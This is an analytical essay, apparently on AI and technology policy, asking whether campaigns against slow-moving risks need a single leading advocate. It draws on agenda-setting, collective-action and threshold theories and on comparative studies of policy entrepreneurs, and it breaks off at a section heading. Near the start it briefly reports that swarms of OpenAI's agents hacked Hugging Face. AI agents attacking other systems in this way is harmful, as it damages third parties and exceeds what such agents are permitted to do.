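# Do technology risks need a leading advocate? Champions and diffuse concern in nuclear, biological and AI policy

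## What a champion is and what makes a risk slow-moving

People tend to remember each campaign against a technological danger by one name, such as Rachel Carson, the American biologist and author, for pesticides and Greta Thunberg for climate change. Those who want governments to act on a newer danger often conclude from this record that their own cause is stuck because it has no such figure. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an essay in Waging Nonviolence from Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, makes this complaint about AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Civil rights had Martin Luther King Jr. and the climate movement has Thunberg, it argues, but AI safety "has yet to find its lead vocalist".

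The essay's full argument is more modest than that line, since leaders are only one of its five ingredients, alongside grievances, trigger events, resources and political opportunities. Its claim that AI had not yet had a trigger event now looks outdated. By September 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), swarms of OpenAI's agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face, a researcher named Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic in protest, and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. The trigger therefore seems to have come before the leader, if one emerges at all. Evidence can help answer whether governments are less likely to act on a technological danger when no one person leads the call for action, and whether groups, institutions or events can make up for the lack of a leader.

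### Champions, entrepreneurs and groups

The closest thing to a scholarly definition of a champion comes from global health. In *Generation of Political Priority for Global Health Initiatives*, Shiffman and Smith (2007) asked why causes such as child immunisation and HIV had at times attracted considerable money while pneumonia and malnutrition, which also do great harm, had attracted very little. One of the eleven factors they listed is leadership, which they define as the presence of individuals who can unite the people working on an issue and whom those people acknowledge as particularly strong champions. Their example is James Grant, a former director of UNICEF.

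When the definition is adapted to technology, a **champion** is a person widely recognised as the leading advocate of action on an issue, who can unite those who care about it and reach those who make the decisions. Fame alone is not enough. A celebrated scientist who gives one alarming interview and then returns to research is well known and may have access to decision-makers, but has not united the people who care about the issue.

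A **policy entrepreneur** is someone, often unknown to the public, who invests time, reputation or money in getting a particular policy adopted. The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984. In his account, quoted in Luetjens's *A primer on policy entrepreneurs*, such people may work inside or outside government and are recognisable by their willingness to invest in the hope of a future return. Abdullah Cholil, an assistant minister in Indonesia, is a fair example. A Center for Global Development brief on maternal mortality lists him among the public health leaders who made the cause a personal priority. The brief calls him a "political champion", which shows how loosely people use the word.

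**Collective leadership** is organised advocacy by a group or coalition in which no single person is indispensable. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, convened a meeting in Washington of politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. The meeting produced a "Pro-Human Declaration", which more than a million people have signed, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*. The declaration has a convenor and a set of demands, and it doesn't seem to depend on any one signatory, although nobody can be sure of that unless a prominent one leaves.

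A coalition can be organised, with staff, money, a common demand and a division of labour, without having a leader the public could name. Shiffman and Smith treat "guiding institutions" (organisations with a mandate to lead an effort) and grassroots mobilisation as factors separate from leadership, so a cause can be strong on both and still have no champion. *Crises are a perpetual restart*, a later comparison of maternal and newborn health in four fragile and conflict-affected settings, rewords the leadership factor to cover "individuals/stakeholder groups". This change of definition suggests that the one-person version was too narrow for those settings, but it doesn't show that groups lead as well as individuals do.

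**Diffuse concern** is worry that many people share but that no person or organisation directs towards a common demand. American unease about AI in early 2026 looked diffuse. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that voters in an NBC News poll had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the unpopular immigration enforcement agency, yet a March rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. "AI safety right now is islands," the campaigner John Sherman told the magazine.

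Diffuse concern can still draw policymakers' attention, though that attention is a long way from a law. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, cites a 2024 study by Schiff, who found that public attention to AI on social media leads attention in the US Congress, but only when people are discussing AI's economic side, not its ethics.

### Two ways for a risk to be slow

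"Slow-moving" covers two situations. In one, harm accumulates, as in the antibiotics example that Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) give in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. Doctors overprescribe antibiotics for years, some bacteria become resistant, and the damage shows up here and there as "superbugs" in hospitals. In the other, people foresee a danger long before it arrives, though it may then develop quickly. For years before COVID-19, experts had said a new pandemic was overdue.

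The difference matters to anyone trying to get a government to act. When harm accumulates, an advocate can count existing victims, though they are scattered and may not know they share a problem. An advocate warning of a future danger has no victims to point to, so has to argue from forecasts and seems alarmist until something happens. A risk can be slow in both ways, as climate change is. People disagree about whether AI risk is slow in either way.

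Boin and colleagues call both situations a "creeping crisis", a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, gives early signs, gets varying amounts of attention, and is inadequately addressed by the authorities. Capano, Mastroianni and colleagues, in *Unpacking Creeping and Transboundary Crises*, object that the label is imprecise because almost every crisis ends up with it. They would distinguish threats that arrive unnoticed from threats in plain sight, and steady "snowball" growth from growth in waves.

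The objection seems right, and it affects what kind of leader is needed. Once a threat is widely known, nobody has to detect it, but somebody still has to turn that knowledge into a decision. The person who can do that may well be different from the person who can detect an unnoticed threat.

A slow-moving risk leaves time to act, and Boin and colleagues explain why authorities tend to waste it. The early signs are diffuse, and the people responsible may not agree that these signs have a common cause. If officials deal well with one symptom, attention drops while the underlying threat keeps growing.

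### Why slow risks seldom force a decision

Most people can hold an opinion about a danger without caring much whether anyone acts on it. **Salience** is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, as distinct from their opinion about it. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, relays a poll from autumn 2026 in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. He also relays the pollster David Shor's ranking of what matters to voters, where AI came 22nd out of 39 issues, even after its salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Both figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), in which 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. A politician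 who ignores a popular but low-salience opinion usually loses little support.

A **focusing event** is a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, that draws public and official attention to a problem. Political scientist Thomas Birkland's stricter definition also requires that the event be rare, that its actual or potential harm fall on an identifiable place or group, and that the public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. In Kingdon's terms, the spill opened a **policy window**, a short period in which a problem, a workable proposal and political willingness coincide.

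Slow risks fail several of Birkland's conditions at once. Experts know about them years before the public does, the harm is spread out, and no particular morning brings the news. DeLeo and colleagues sort disease outbreaks by how fast the case numbers grow and how long the outbreak lasts:

| | Short outbreak | Long outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases grow gradually** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little notice from US policymakers | Avian influenza: years of worry, some preparation in advance |
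| **Cases grow rapidly** | SARS, 2003: a burst of attention that faded | COVID-19: several policy windows, used mostly for relief |

They also counted mentions of five diseases in the *New York Times* and in the record of congressional debates from 1995 to 2020. Only SARS and COVID-19 had a statistically significant effect on the number of mentions in both sources, and both diseases are in the fast row. These counts measure how much the diseases were discussed, not whether good policy followed.

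The avian influenza case, by contrast, shows that a slow risk can get a policy response without a disaster, at least where a public health bureaucracy already exists to receive the warning. The outbreak never became a pandemic, but the prospect of one led American policymakers to re-examine both vaccine liability laws and how they organise for health emergencies.

A disaster does not guarantee a response either. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change the dominant issues in their field, but that the effect depends on the event and the policy community around it. According to Signé's summary of that work, the difference depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. DeLeo and colleagues add that one-off events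 tend not to open policy windows, which open as experience with a problem accumulates.

This makes it plausible that slow risks need a champion more than sudden ones do. If windows for changing policy are few and short, somebody has to keep the allies together and the proposal up to date in the years between them, and recognise the next window when it comes. But a well-funded institution could do that too, without depending on one person's energy or lifespan.

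### Three versions of the claim

"The cause needs a leader" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them:

- A champion is necessary. Without one, governments don't act.
- A champion raises the chance of action, other things being equal.
- The work a champion does has to get done, but others can do it.

One clear case of major policy without a champion would disprove the first version. Shiffman and Smith think it likely that none of their eleven factors, including leadership, is necessary or sufficient. Their counterexamples concern other factors (HIV drew support although experts disagreed, and polio did although its toll was small), so they don't settle whether leadership is necessary.

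They do endorse the second version, based on earlier research on collective action, but their own case can't confirm it. They studied the Safe Motherhood Initiative, which began in 1987 with the aim of halving deaths in childbirth by 2000 and which they still judged to be in an early phase after two decades. It had trouble with its actors, its ideas, its political context and the nature of the problem all at once, so nobody can say how much difference better leadership would have made. They acknowledge that their method makes confounding factors hard to control. Success stories are hard to interpret for the same reason. Child health had Grant, but it also had an effective task force, which Grant had led, and cheap vaccines that worked.

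The third version is the easiest to believe and, left vague, the hardest to refute, because after any success one can find somebody who did something useful. It becomes testable once the list of tasks is fixed in advance:

- *Noticing the danger*, or seeing that scattered harms have one cause.
- *Framing it*, so that people outside the field understand what is wrong and who could fix it.
- *Uniting allies* who would otherwise make competing demands.
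- *Reaching decision-makers*, which takes access and credibility.
- *Persisting for years*, including those in which nobody is interested.

Most of these tasks appear in Luetjens's account of what successful policy entrepreneurs do, so they are not limited to famous people. There is also some reason to think that different people can do different tasks. Signé describes the "problem broker", a role that the political scientist Åsa Knaggård identified in 2015. A problem broker gets others to see a matter as a public problem and leaves the solutions to other people. If the third version is right, every task should have been done by someone in the successful cases, and in some of the failures at least one task should have been left undone.

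Four questions help to tell the versions apart in any historical case.

1. *Who did each part of the work?* If one person did nearly all of it, the case supports the stronger versions. If a dozen people did, the famous name may be a convenience of memory.
2. *What else changed at the time?* A disaster, a new government or a cheap substitute could account for the policy. Even a famous person can matter as an event. Boin and colleagues note that the Reagan administration began to treat AIDS as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, and Hudson's effect came from his death, without any long campaign behind it.
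3. *What policy followed, and how soon?* Shiffman and Smith distinguish leaders who express concern, governments that enact policies, and budgets that match the problem. Many campaigns get the first and stop there. A gap of twenty years between the warning and the law also leaves a lot of room for other causes.
4. *Did action continue once the person was gone?* If it collapsed, the person was probably doing something nobody else could or would do. If it went on, the champion may never have been essential, or may have built an institution that took over the work. Only the answer to the first question can separate those two.

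## Theories of why one advocate could matter

A case history can show who did what, but it's hard to know which of those acts mattered without a theory of how advocacy influences a government. Political scientists, economists and sociologists have proposed several theories. The advocate's role differs widely among them, and in some almost anyone could fill it.

### Joining a problem to a proposal

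Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972. They argued that in a loosely run organisation, problems, solutions and people looking for something to decide drift around separately, and what gets done depends a good deal on which of them happen to meet. According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Kingdon applied this idea to the US federal government, interviewing more than 240 participants, mostly in transport and health policy.

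Kingdon's model, as Signé describes it, has three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and refine proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and swings in public mood. The streams develop on separate timetables, so experts can spend ten years on a licensing scheme that no minister wants, and a minister can win office promising to fix a problem that nobody has a scheme for.

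Somebody has to join the streams, and *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024) lists what the job requires: a persuasive story about the problem, a moment when policymakers will listen, and a solution that is ready before the entrepreneur draws attention to the problem. A campaigner who has spent years raising the alarm but has no bill ready when an accident happens may get brief news coverage but little change in policy.

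Petridou and colleagues argue that this joining would not be possible without entrepreneurs. This is nearly true by definition, since scholars would call whoever joined the streams the entrepreneur. The claim also isn't specific to champions, since entrepreneurs may be unknown to the public and needn't favour caution or even be individuals. Khanal and colleagues (2025), whom Signé cites, describe the big technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" that promote some problems over others, offer their own platforms as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research.

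According to a tally often attributed to Kingdon, entrepreneurs mattered in 15 of his 23 case studies. Even if the tally is accurate, it doesn't show how many entrepreneurs pushed just as hard and failed. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, which, as Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* points out, suggests that their surroundings matter more than their actions. But he was describing a very large political system. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) thinks that entrepreneurs in smaller systems have more chance of moving the streams themselves. On that view, a champion should make more difference in a city or a small country than in Washington.

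An issue that reaches the agenda also still needs a decision. Later scholars split the process into an agenda window, in which a problem is matched with a proposal, and a decision window, in which somebody has to gather the votes. In a 2024 revision of that model, which Signé also reports, Øvald argues that the agenda window usually produces only a commitment to act, and that different people, skilled at bargaining and building coalitions, have to carry it further. A celebrated campaigner may be very good at winning the commitment but of little use in the bargaining. If so, a cause without a champion might still succeed with two or three competent but little-known people, provided that one of them has a proposal ready.

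### Paying the starting costs

Kingdon assumes that somebody will put in the years of preparation. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why that is a strong assumption.

Suppose a safety law would make each of a million people $100 better off, and a $2 million campaign would win it. The total benefit is fifty times the cost, and an equal share of the cost is only $2. But if the chance of success rises in proportion to the money raised, one person's $2 raises it by only one in a million, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to that person. Anyone who keeps the $2 still benefits from the law if other people pay for the campaign. Olson concluded that large groups will often fail to pursue an interest that every member shares, unless somebody compels them to contribute or offers contributors something that others can't have. Small groups do better, and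 a single member with a large enough stake may pay for everything alone.

A leader can cover starting costs that no ordinary member would, such as the first office, the legal drafting and a year or two without a salary. People do volunteer for this, partly because they gain a reputation, a political career or a clear conscience. But supporter number 500,000 still gets only a hundredth of a cent's worth of law for her $2. A foundation or a trade union can also pay the starting costs as easily as a person can, so Olson's problem gives no special reason to want a champion.

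The better reason is that an advocate can help people who aren't free riders to coordinate. Many would happily join a march of 50,000 but would feel foolish in a march of thirty. They lack a date, a place and a demand that each expects the others to choose. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point, and a well-known person can serve as one. If everybody who worries about a danger follows the same advocate, each can assume that the others have heard the same call. Groups without leaders can also agree on a date, but Jo Freeman and Zeynep Tufekci, who both studied such groups, describe the trouble they have afterwards.

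People may stay away from a public gathering because they are waiting for others to join them, or because they hope to benefit without taking part. It should be possible to tell these explanations apart if organisers can credibly announce that a large crowd is coming. People who were waiting for company would turn up, while those hoping for a free ride would have even more reason to stay at home. Being visible to everyone would be a champion's main contribution only if people were waiting for company.

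### How one person can tip a crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses simple arithmetic to show that groups can behave strangely when people wait for others to act first. Granovetter gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to also cover strikes, votes and the spread of inventions.

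In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of rioters they must see before joining in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anybody. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the same instigator still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters and sees only one. The riot ends with one rioter, although the average threshold in the crowd has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

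Let *r(t)* be the share of the crowd that has joined by time *t*, and let *F(x)* be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then *r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*, and the process stops when *F(r) = r*. When one person is rioting in the original crowd, the riot grows because two people have thresholds of 1 or lower. In the altered crowd, it stops there because only the person already rioting has a threshold that low.

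One individual can therefore decide the outcome, and that individual is the first follower, who has no obvious distinction beyond being slightly less cautious than the next person. The instigator is present in both crowds and does the same thing in each. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and, in the second, a "demented troublemaker" watched by solid citizens. Historians of a campaign could easily make the same mistake. Of two equally able advocates, one might become famous because a single early supporter turned up, and people would later attribute that success to charisma.

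The model also fits a public that mostly favours some action but doesn't take it. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the extreme example of 100 people who all have a threshold of 1, meaning each will act once one other person has. They are far keener than Granovetter's first crowd, but nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody ever acts. This is about the best theoretical case for a champion, since diffuse concern is strong and one person willing to go first would lead all the others to act.

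But Macy and Evtushenko also found that the result depends on people following their thresholds perfectly. In their simulations, people could act early or hang back at random, with a probability that depended on how far the crowd was from their threshold. At the milder of the two main noise settings, each person in Granovetter's stalled crowd with a threshold of 2 would have about a 45% chance of joining at every step while one rioter was active, so the stall probably wouldn't last long. Most of the extreme sensitivity to one person's threshold disappeared, and crowds with no instigator could start by accident. The effect grew with the size of the group, and they suggest that it may help to explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. In a country of millions, then, someone may go first by chance, and it matters less who that person is.

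None of this is evidence about real campaigns, because Granovetter's article included no empirical test and his square is a place where everybody can see everybody. He recognised that in real life people mostly see their friends and neighbours, so a movement can stall because the next person in line doesn't know how many others have already joined. Fame therefore has a more specific use than inspiration, because someone the whole country can see makes scattered supporters visible to one another. This ought to matter a good deal if John Sherman is right that AI safety is "islands".

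### Spreading a norm or an alarm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, also describes a threshold in how states come to treat some conduct as unacceptable. The process begins with norm entrepreneurs, people who name a practice and persuade others that it is wrong. One of Finnemore and Sikkink's examples is Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw wounded soldiers left untended after the Battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found the Red Cross. Once a critical mass of states accepts the norm (they suggest about a third), others follow largely to keep their standing. Eventually, most people stop thinking of following the norm as a choice.

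In Finnemore and Sikkink's theory, norm entrepreneurs, the people who promote a new norm, matter a lot at the start and very little after the tipping point. Even at the start, they thought, these people need an organisation to work from. If they are right, a new danger should produce no new norm unless a norm entrepreneur takes it up. A norm that spread without any identifiable promoter would be evidence against their theory.

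An advocate can also change what people believe about the danger. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein built on the psychological finding that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. Each repetition of a warning therefore makes it seem more plausible, which leads to more repetition. People who privately doubt the warning may keep quiet for fear of seeming callous, so apparent agreement grows. Kuran and Sunstein called the activists who start this process "availability entrepreneurs". One of their cases was Love Canal, in New York State, where a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised her neighbours over buried chemical waste. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the alarm there was much greater than the evidence of harm justified, though it helped to produce a major federal clean-up law.

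Such a process is a poor guide to the truth, as a small calculation shows. Suppose everyone has a private impression of whether a danger is real, with a 60% chance of being right, and people speak in turn. If the first two raise the alarm, a third person with a reassuring impression will sensibly side with them, since it is two against one, and everybody afterwards is in the same position. The first two will both raise the alarm 36% of the time if the danger is real (0.6 × 0.6) and 16% of the time if it is imaginary (0.4 × 0.4). After that, the two cases look the same, and even a million people repeating the warning add no evidence to what the first two provided. So the number of people who shared Jacob Coxon's warning about AI, for instance, is very weak evidence about whether he is right.

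Anyone who wants a champion for a particular cause ought to worry that whatever makes an advocate effective at starting a cascade would work equally well for a mistaken one. A government that responds to the best-known advocate will sometimes spend its effort on the wrong danger.

### Accounts that can do without a champion

The political scientist Peter Haas, who wrote mainly in the late 1980s and early 1990s, argued that officials facing a technical problem they don't understand turn to people who do. If those specialists form an **epistemic community**, with shared beliefs about the causes and the remedy, and some of them hold posts in ministries and international bodies, governments will tend to adopt what they recommend. Haas's best-known early case was the effort to clean up the Mediterranean, in which states otherwise on bad terms cooperated.

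Haas would expect governments to act wherever experts agree and have access to policymakers, even without a champion. It would weaken the theory if governments repeatedly failed to act under those conditions until a public figure took up the cause. It would also weaken the theory if governments acted without expert agreement. HIV attracted money while its experts were still arguing, which is already awkward for any strong version of the theory.

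Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith thought that experts usually take sides in policy disputes. In their advocacy coalition framework, researchers line up with like-minded officials, legislators, journalists and campaigners, and an opposing coalition does the same. Each coalition holds together for a decade or more because its members share basic beliefs about the policy. Major change usually comes when an outside shock, such as an election or a disaster, shifts power between the coalitions, and smaller change comes as they learn. The framework usefully includes opponents, whom stories about champions tend to leave out.

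Sabatier would expect a cause with no champion to win whenever its coalition is well placed when a shock occurs. Evidence against his theory would include lasting policy won by one person without a coalition, or a strong coalition that fell apart when one member left.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to explain why most policies barely change for decades and then change abruptly. In Signé's account of their work, a "policy monopoly" controls both how people define an issue and which institutions may decide on it. While the monopoly lasts, new evidence has little effect. The monopoly breaks down when newcomers gain access to decisions, often by "venue shopping", taking the question to a different level of government or to the courts in search of a more sympathetic hearing.

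This theory conflicts less with the champion theory than it first appears to. Shockley (2017) observes that Baumgartner and Jones seem to place policy entrepreneurs "front and center", as people who manipulate both the image of a policy and the venue that decides on it. But Baumgartner and Jones allow for many entrepreneurs at once, each trying a different court or committee. Without a single leader, they would expect policy to stay still for a long time and then change suddenly once any challenger found a receptive venue. It would count against their theory if policy kept pace with a growing danger in small, regular steps under the same insiders, or if policy monopolies with many challengers broke up only where one advocate dominated.

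Researchers who study deliberate inaction ask why governments do nothing even when they could act. McConnell and ’t Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, count something as inaction only if a plausible alternative existed, and distinguish five types. The right-hand column below shows where a champion might help, as inferred from these types.

| Type of inaction | Why nothing happens | What an advocate could change |
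|---|---|---|
| Calculated | Policymakers choose to wait, for more evidence or for the issue to "ripen" | Raise the political cost of waiting |
| Ideological | They believe that markets, communities or individuals should deal with it | Little, short of changing their convictions |
| Imposed | Powerful opponents or institutions would block any action | Perhaps help to build a coalition strong enough to get past them |
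| Reluctant | They have no money, or no tool that works | Very little by publicity; a policy entrepreneur with a workable tool could do more |
| Inadvertent | The warning never registers | A great deal, by making them notice |

Real cases mix the types. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, there were warnings about risky mortgages, but officials who believed that markets correct themselves could read the same signs as normal. McConnell and ’t Hart expect inaction to last longest when its causes reinforce one another, as when an official puts off an unpleasant decision, the official's agency is preoccupied with something else, and the government above them hopes the trouble will pass.

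Lack of a leader may therefore not be what holds a cause back. A cause facing imposed or reluctant inaction could find an advocate like Rachel Carson and still get nowhere. The fair test is to compare governments with similar opponents, budgets and available tools. If those with a prominent advocate acted and the others didn't, this explanation would be much less convincing. McConnell and ’t Hart add that there is no reason in principle to prefer action to inaction, and that officials who wait are sometimes right.

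### Do slow risks need a champion more?

These theories supply the parts of an argument that slow-moving risks depend on champions more than sudden ones do. Its premises aren't equally strong.

The argument begins with the claim that slow risks open few policy windows. Gradual change shows up in statistics, and the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* observes that governments often ignore such figures, while interest groups, agencies and entrepreneurs use them to promote ideas they already favour. This supports the claim for the problem stream. But elections also open windows, and most democracies hold them every few years whether or not there has been a disaster. Windows for slow risks are therefore probably not rare enough to support the argument.

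The next premise, that a policy window is useless without a proposal and allies already in place, is better supported. Kingdon found that solutions take a long time to "soften" into something that many people can accept, so nobody can do this work in the fortnight after an accident.

Olson argues that ordinary supporters won't help maintain a campaign in quiet years. The problem is worse when the danger is distant, because the people who would benefit most may be children or not yet born, and can't contribute. His argument applies at least to volunteers and small donors, but not to people paid to do the work.

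The argument also depends on the premise that only an unusually committed individual will fill the gap. This is its weakest premise, because a foundation or a government agency can do that work too.

Institutions can also outlast individual campaigners. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a policy window opening in any given year. A campaigner who can keep going for 25 years then has a 28% chance of never seeing one, and a campaigner who burns out after ten years has a 60% chance. For an organisation that lasts 75 years, the chance is about 2%. The 5% is invented, but whenever windows are rare, relying on one person's career works less well the more slowly the risk develops. The rarity of windows is therefore a reason to want an institution.

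The best argument for needing an advocate is that an institution can survive without staying interested in a risk. An agency can become so absorbed in its existing priorities that it overlooks everything else. McConnell and ’t Hart cite a study by Amy Zegart, who found that before the attacks of September 2001 the CIA was still too stuck in its Cold War outlook to act on the threat from Al Qaeda. Someone has to keep reminding the organisation of a danger that hasn't happened yet. That could be a famous founder, or equally a succession of directors. If slow risks need a champion, attention to them should fade when that person dies or retires, even where the institution keeps its staff and budget.

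## Studies that compare places and causes with and without a leader

To learn whether attention fades when an advocate leaves or grows when one arrives, researchers have to compare causes or places that have a leader with others that don't. Fair comparisons are hard to arrange because advocates choose which causes to join, and historians mostly write about the causes that won.

An invented example shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Suppose there are 200 causes, and champions make no difference to any of them. Fifty are promising, with a 60% chance of success, and 150 are long shots, with a 10% chance. Talented advocates prefer causes that are likely to win, so 40 of the promising causes get a champion but only 30 of the long shots do. On average, 27 of the 70 causes with a champion will succeed (39%), compared with 18 of the 130 without one (14%). Comparing these rates would wrongly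 suggest that a champion nearly triples the chance of success.

Selective memory adds to the problem. In this example 43 champions fail, and few people would write their biographies. A reader who had heard only of the 45 successes would find a champion in 60% of them, and would probably be told of one in some of the others, because someone is usually willing to be called the leader after a victory.

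To get around this, a researcher has to study failures as well as successes and decide who counts as a leader without knowing the outcome. It also helps if a leader emerged in one place and not another for reasons unrelated to the cause's prospects. Very few studies meet all three criteria.

### School choice and Erin's Law

In *Policy entrepreneurs and the diffusion of innovation* (1997), the political scientist Michael Mintrom studied school choice, the idea that parents should be able to pick a school instead of accepting the one assigned to them. He made sure to include places where nothing happened. Mossberger (2001), reviewing Mintrom's later book *Policy Entrepreneurs and School Choice*, lists choice among public schools, charter schools, and private and publicly funded vouchers as forms of school choice.

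Mintrom studied the 48 contiguous American states from 1987 through 1992. He surveyed members of the education policy elite in each state by mail and used their answers to identify policy entrepreneurs promoting school choice. He found them in 26 states, which left 22 for comparison.

He then used event history analysis, which estimates how likely a state that has not yet acted is to act in a given year. Each state contributes one observation a year until it acts, and then drops out. For example, a state that first took up school choice in 1989 would contribute two years of inaction and one of action, while a state that never took it up would contribute six years of inaction. The analysis therefore includes states that had not acted by the end of the period, and it can account for things that change from year to year, such as how many neighbouring states have already acted.

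In a common version of the method, *p* is the chance that a state acts this year, given that it hasn't done so before, and

*log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bE + cX*

where *E* is 1 if an entrepreneur is active in the state and 0 if not, and *X* stands for the other influences. If *b* is positive, a state with an entrepreneur is more likely to act than an otherwise similar state without one. Even a modest effect adds up. If the yearly chance is 5% without an entrepreneur and *b* is 0.7, the yearly chance with one is just under 10%. Over six years, the chance of acting at least once rises from 26% to 45%. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

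Mintrom analysed separately whether legislatures considered school choice and whether they approved it. The presence and actions of entrepreneurs significantly raised the probability of both, after he controlled for rival explanations. The effect on approval suggests that entrepreneurs did more than publicise the idea, but some of this effect may carry over from the earlier stage, since a legislature can't approve something it hasn't considered.

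Wikisum's *Mintrom*, a set of anonymous student notes, raises two obvious objections. Entrepreneurs tend to emerge where the government already seems receptive, and survey respondents remember advocates whose bills got a hearing better than those whose bills did not. Both problems would make entrepreneurs look more effective than they were. Statistical controls help with receptiveness only to the extent that somebody has measured it, and they don't help with memory at all.

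Even at face value, the finding is about people known to education insiders in their own states, not about champions. These entrepreneurs also seem to have depended on other people. *Policy Networks And Innovation Diffusion* (Mintrom and Vergari, 1998), a follow-up using the same kind of analysis, found that entrepreneurs more involved in policy networks were significantly more likely to achieve their legislative goals.

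A study of Erin's Law, a policy of teaching children about sexual abuse to prevent it, comes closer to testing the effect of a single champion. The law's leading advocate, Erin Merryn, travelled to 39 states between 2011 and 2019, and 35 states adopted it. Vallett (2021) found that her influence as a policy entrepreneur was the most important factor in adoption. He thinks it mattered most where legislators lacked the resources to develop a policy quickly themselves, because Merryn could supply the expertise.

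The raw counts are limited evidence that Merryn's visits led states to adopt the law. She visited all but 11 states, which leaves few unvisited states for comparison. She must have visited at least 24 of the states that adopted the law, but at least four of the states she visited did not adopt it. Her visits also weren't random, because a legislator who already has a bill and wants publicity for it has good reason to invite her.

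Erin's Law was also unusually easy to ask for, since few legislators would want to be seen opposing it. Vallett notes that Merryn had little analysis to support her case and no guarantee that the law would prevent abuse, but her passion and boldness persuaded legislators anyway. This is evidence that one advocate can move many legislatures, and that they may not check carefully whether the advocate's solution works.

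### The cases nobody writes up

*Wind(ow) of Change* (Frisch Aviram, Cohen and Beeri, 2020) reviewed 229 articles on policy entrepreneurs published between 1984 and 2017. It classified the entrepreneurs by sector, policy field, level of government and whether they were individuals or groups. It also listed their strategies and tested which kinds of entrepreneur used which ones. The review is a useful guide to what entrepreneurs do, but it can't show how often they succeed, because the literature consists largely of case studies of success.

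Successes outnumber failures even where reviewers have looked for failures. Of 98 published cases of entrepreneurship by officials in local and regional government, 78% ended in the desired change and 20% in failure. Real attempts to change policy are unlikely to succeed that often. Close to 60% of these cases involved several entrepreneurs working together, which weakens the literature as evidence of what one person can do.

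The usual way of finding an entrepreneur adds to the problem because it excludes advocates who failed. A researcher starts with a policy that passed, looks back for whoever seems to have been responsible, and checks that this person behaved as entrepreneurs are supposed to. Asking officials or experts to nominate people brings in some failed advocates, but mostly well-connected ones.

Researchers studying fracking policy in Pennsylvania used software to extract the names of people and organisations from 3,746 articles in three local newspapers. They checked the names by hand and sent a survey to everyone whose email address they could find or guess. The survey reached 996 people, and 121 responded. Thirty-seven of them counted as entrepreneurs, which meant they had invested enough in advocacy (for instance, five years or more than 5% of a yearly budget), had a policy goal, worked with at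 least one other person, and either used a recognised strategy or had a relevant advantage such as expertise.

This improves the sample by including people who failed. But the researchers chose the cut-offs partly from their own experience of advocacy, and requiring ten years instead of five could produce a different number. Likewise, a state or country reported to have had no entrepreneur may have had one who fell below a study's threshold or whom nobody interviewed.

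With that caution, some comparisons do include failures, and their results conflict. Crow's case studies of Colorado communities that were considering whether to apply for a new kind of water right fit the theory neatly, with entrepreneurs active in the communities that went ahead and absent from the others. Other cases don't fit:

- Smith (2010) found that efforts to change degree requirements for nurses failed in three American states that had an entrepreneur and succeeded in a fourth that had none.
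- Botterill (2013) found that several entrepreneurial efforts failed to win a national drought programme in the United States, while Australia adopted one without an entrepreneur.
- Munira and Fritzen (2007) found no clear entrepreneur behind Thailand's adoption of a new vaccine programme.

A country where researchers couldn't find even an obscure entrepreneur presumably had no champion for that policy either. Such cases count against the claim that governments never act without a champion, at least for policy in general. The evidence is still consistent with the claim that a champion makes action more likely, because we would expect a few exceptions in each direction if leadership helped but wasn't decisive.

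### Exiled revolutionaries in American towns

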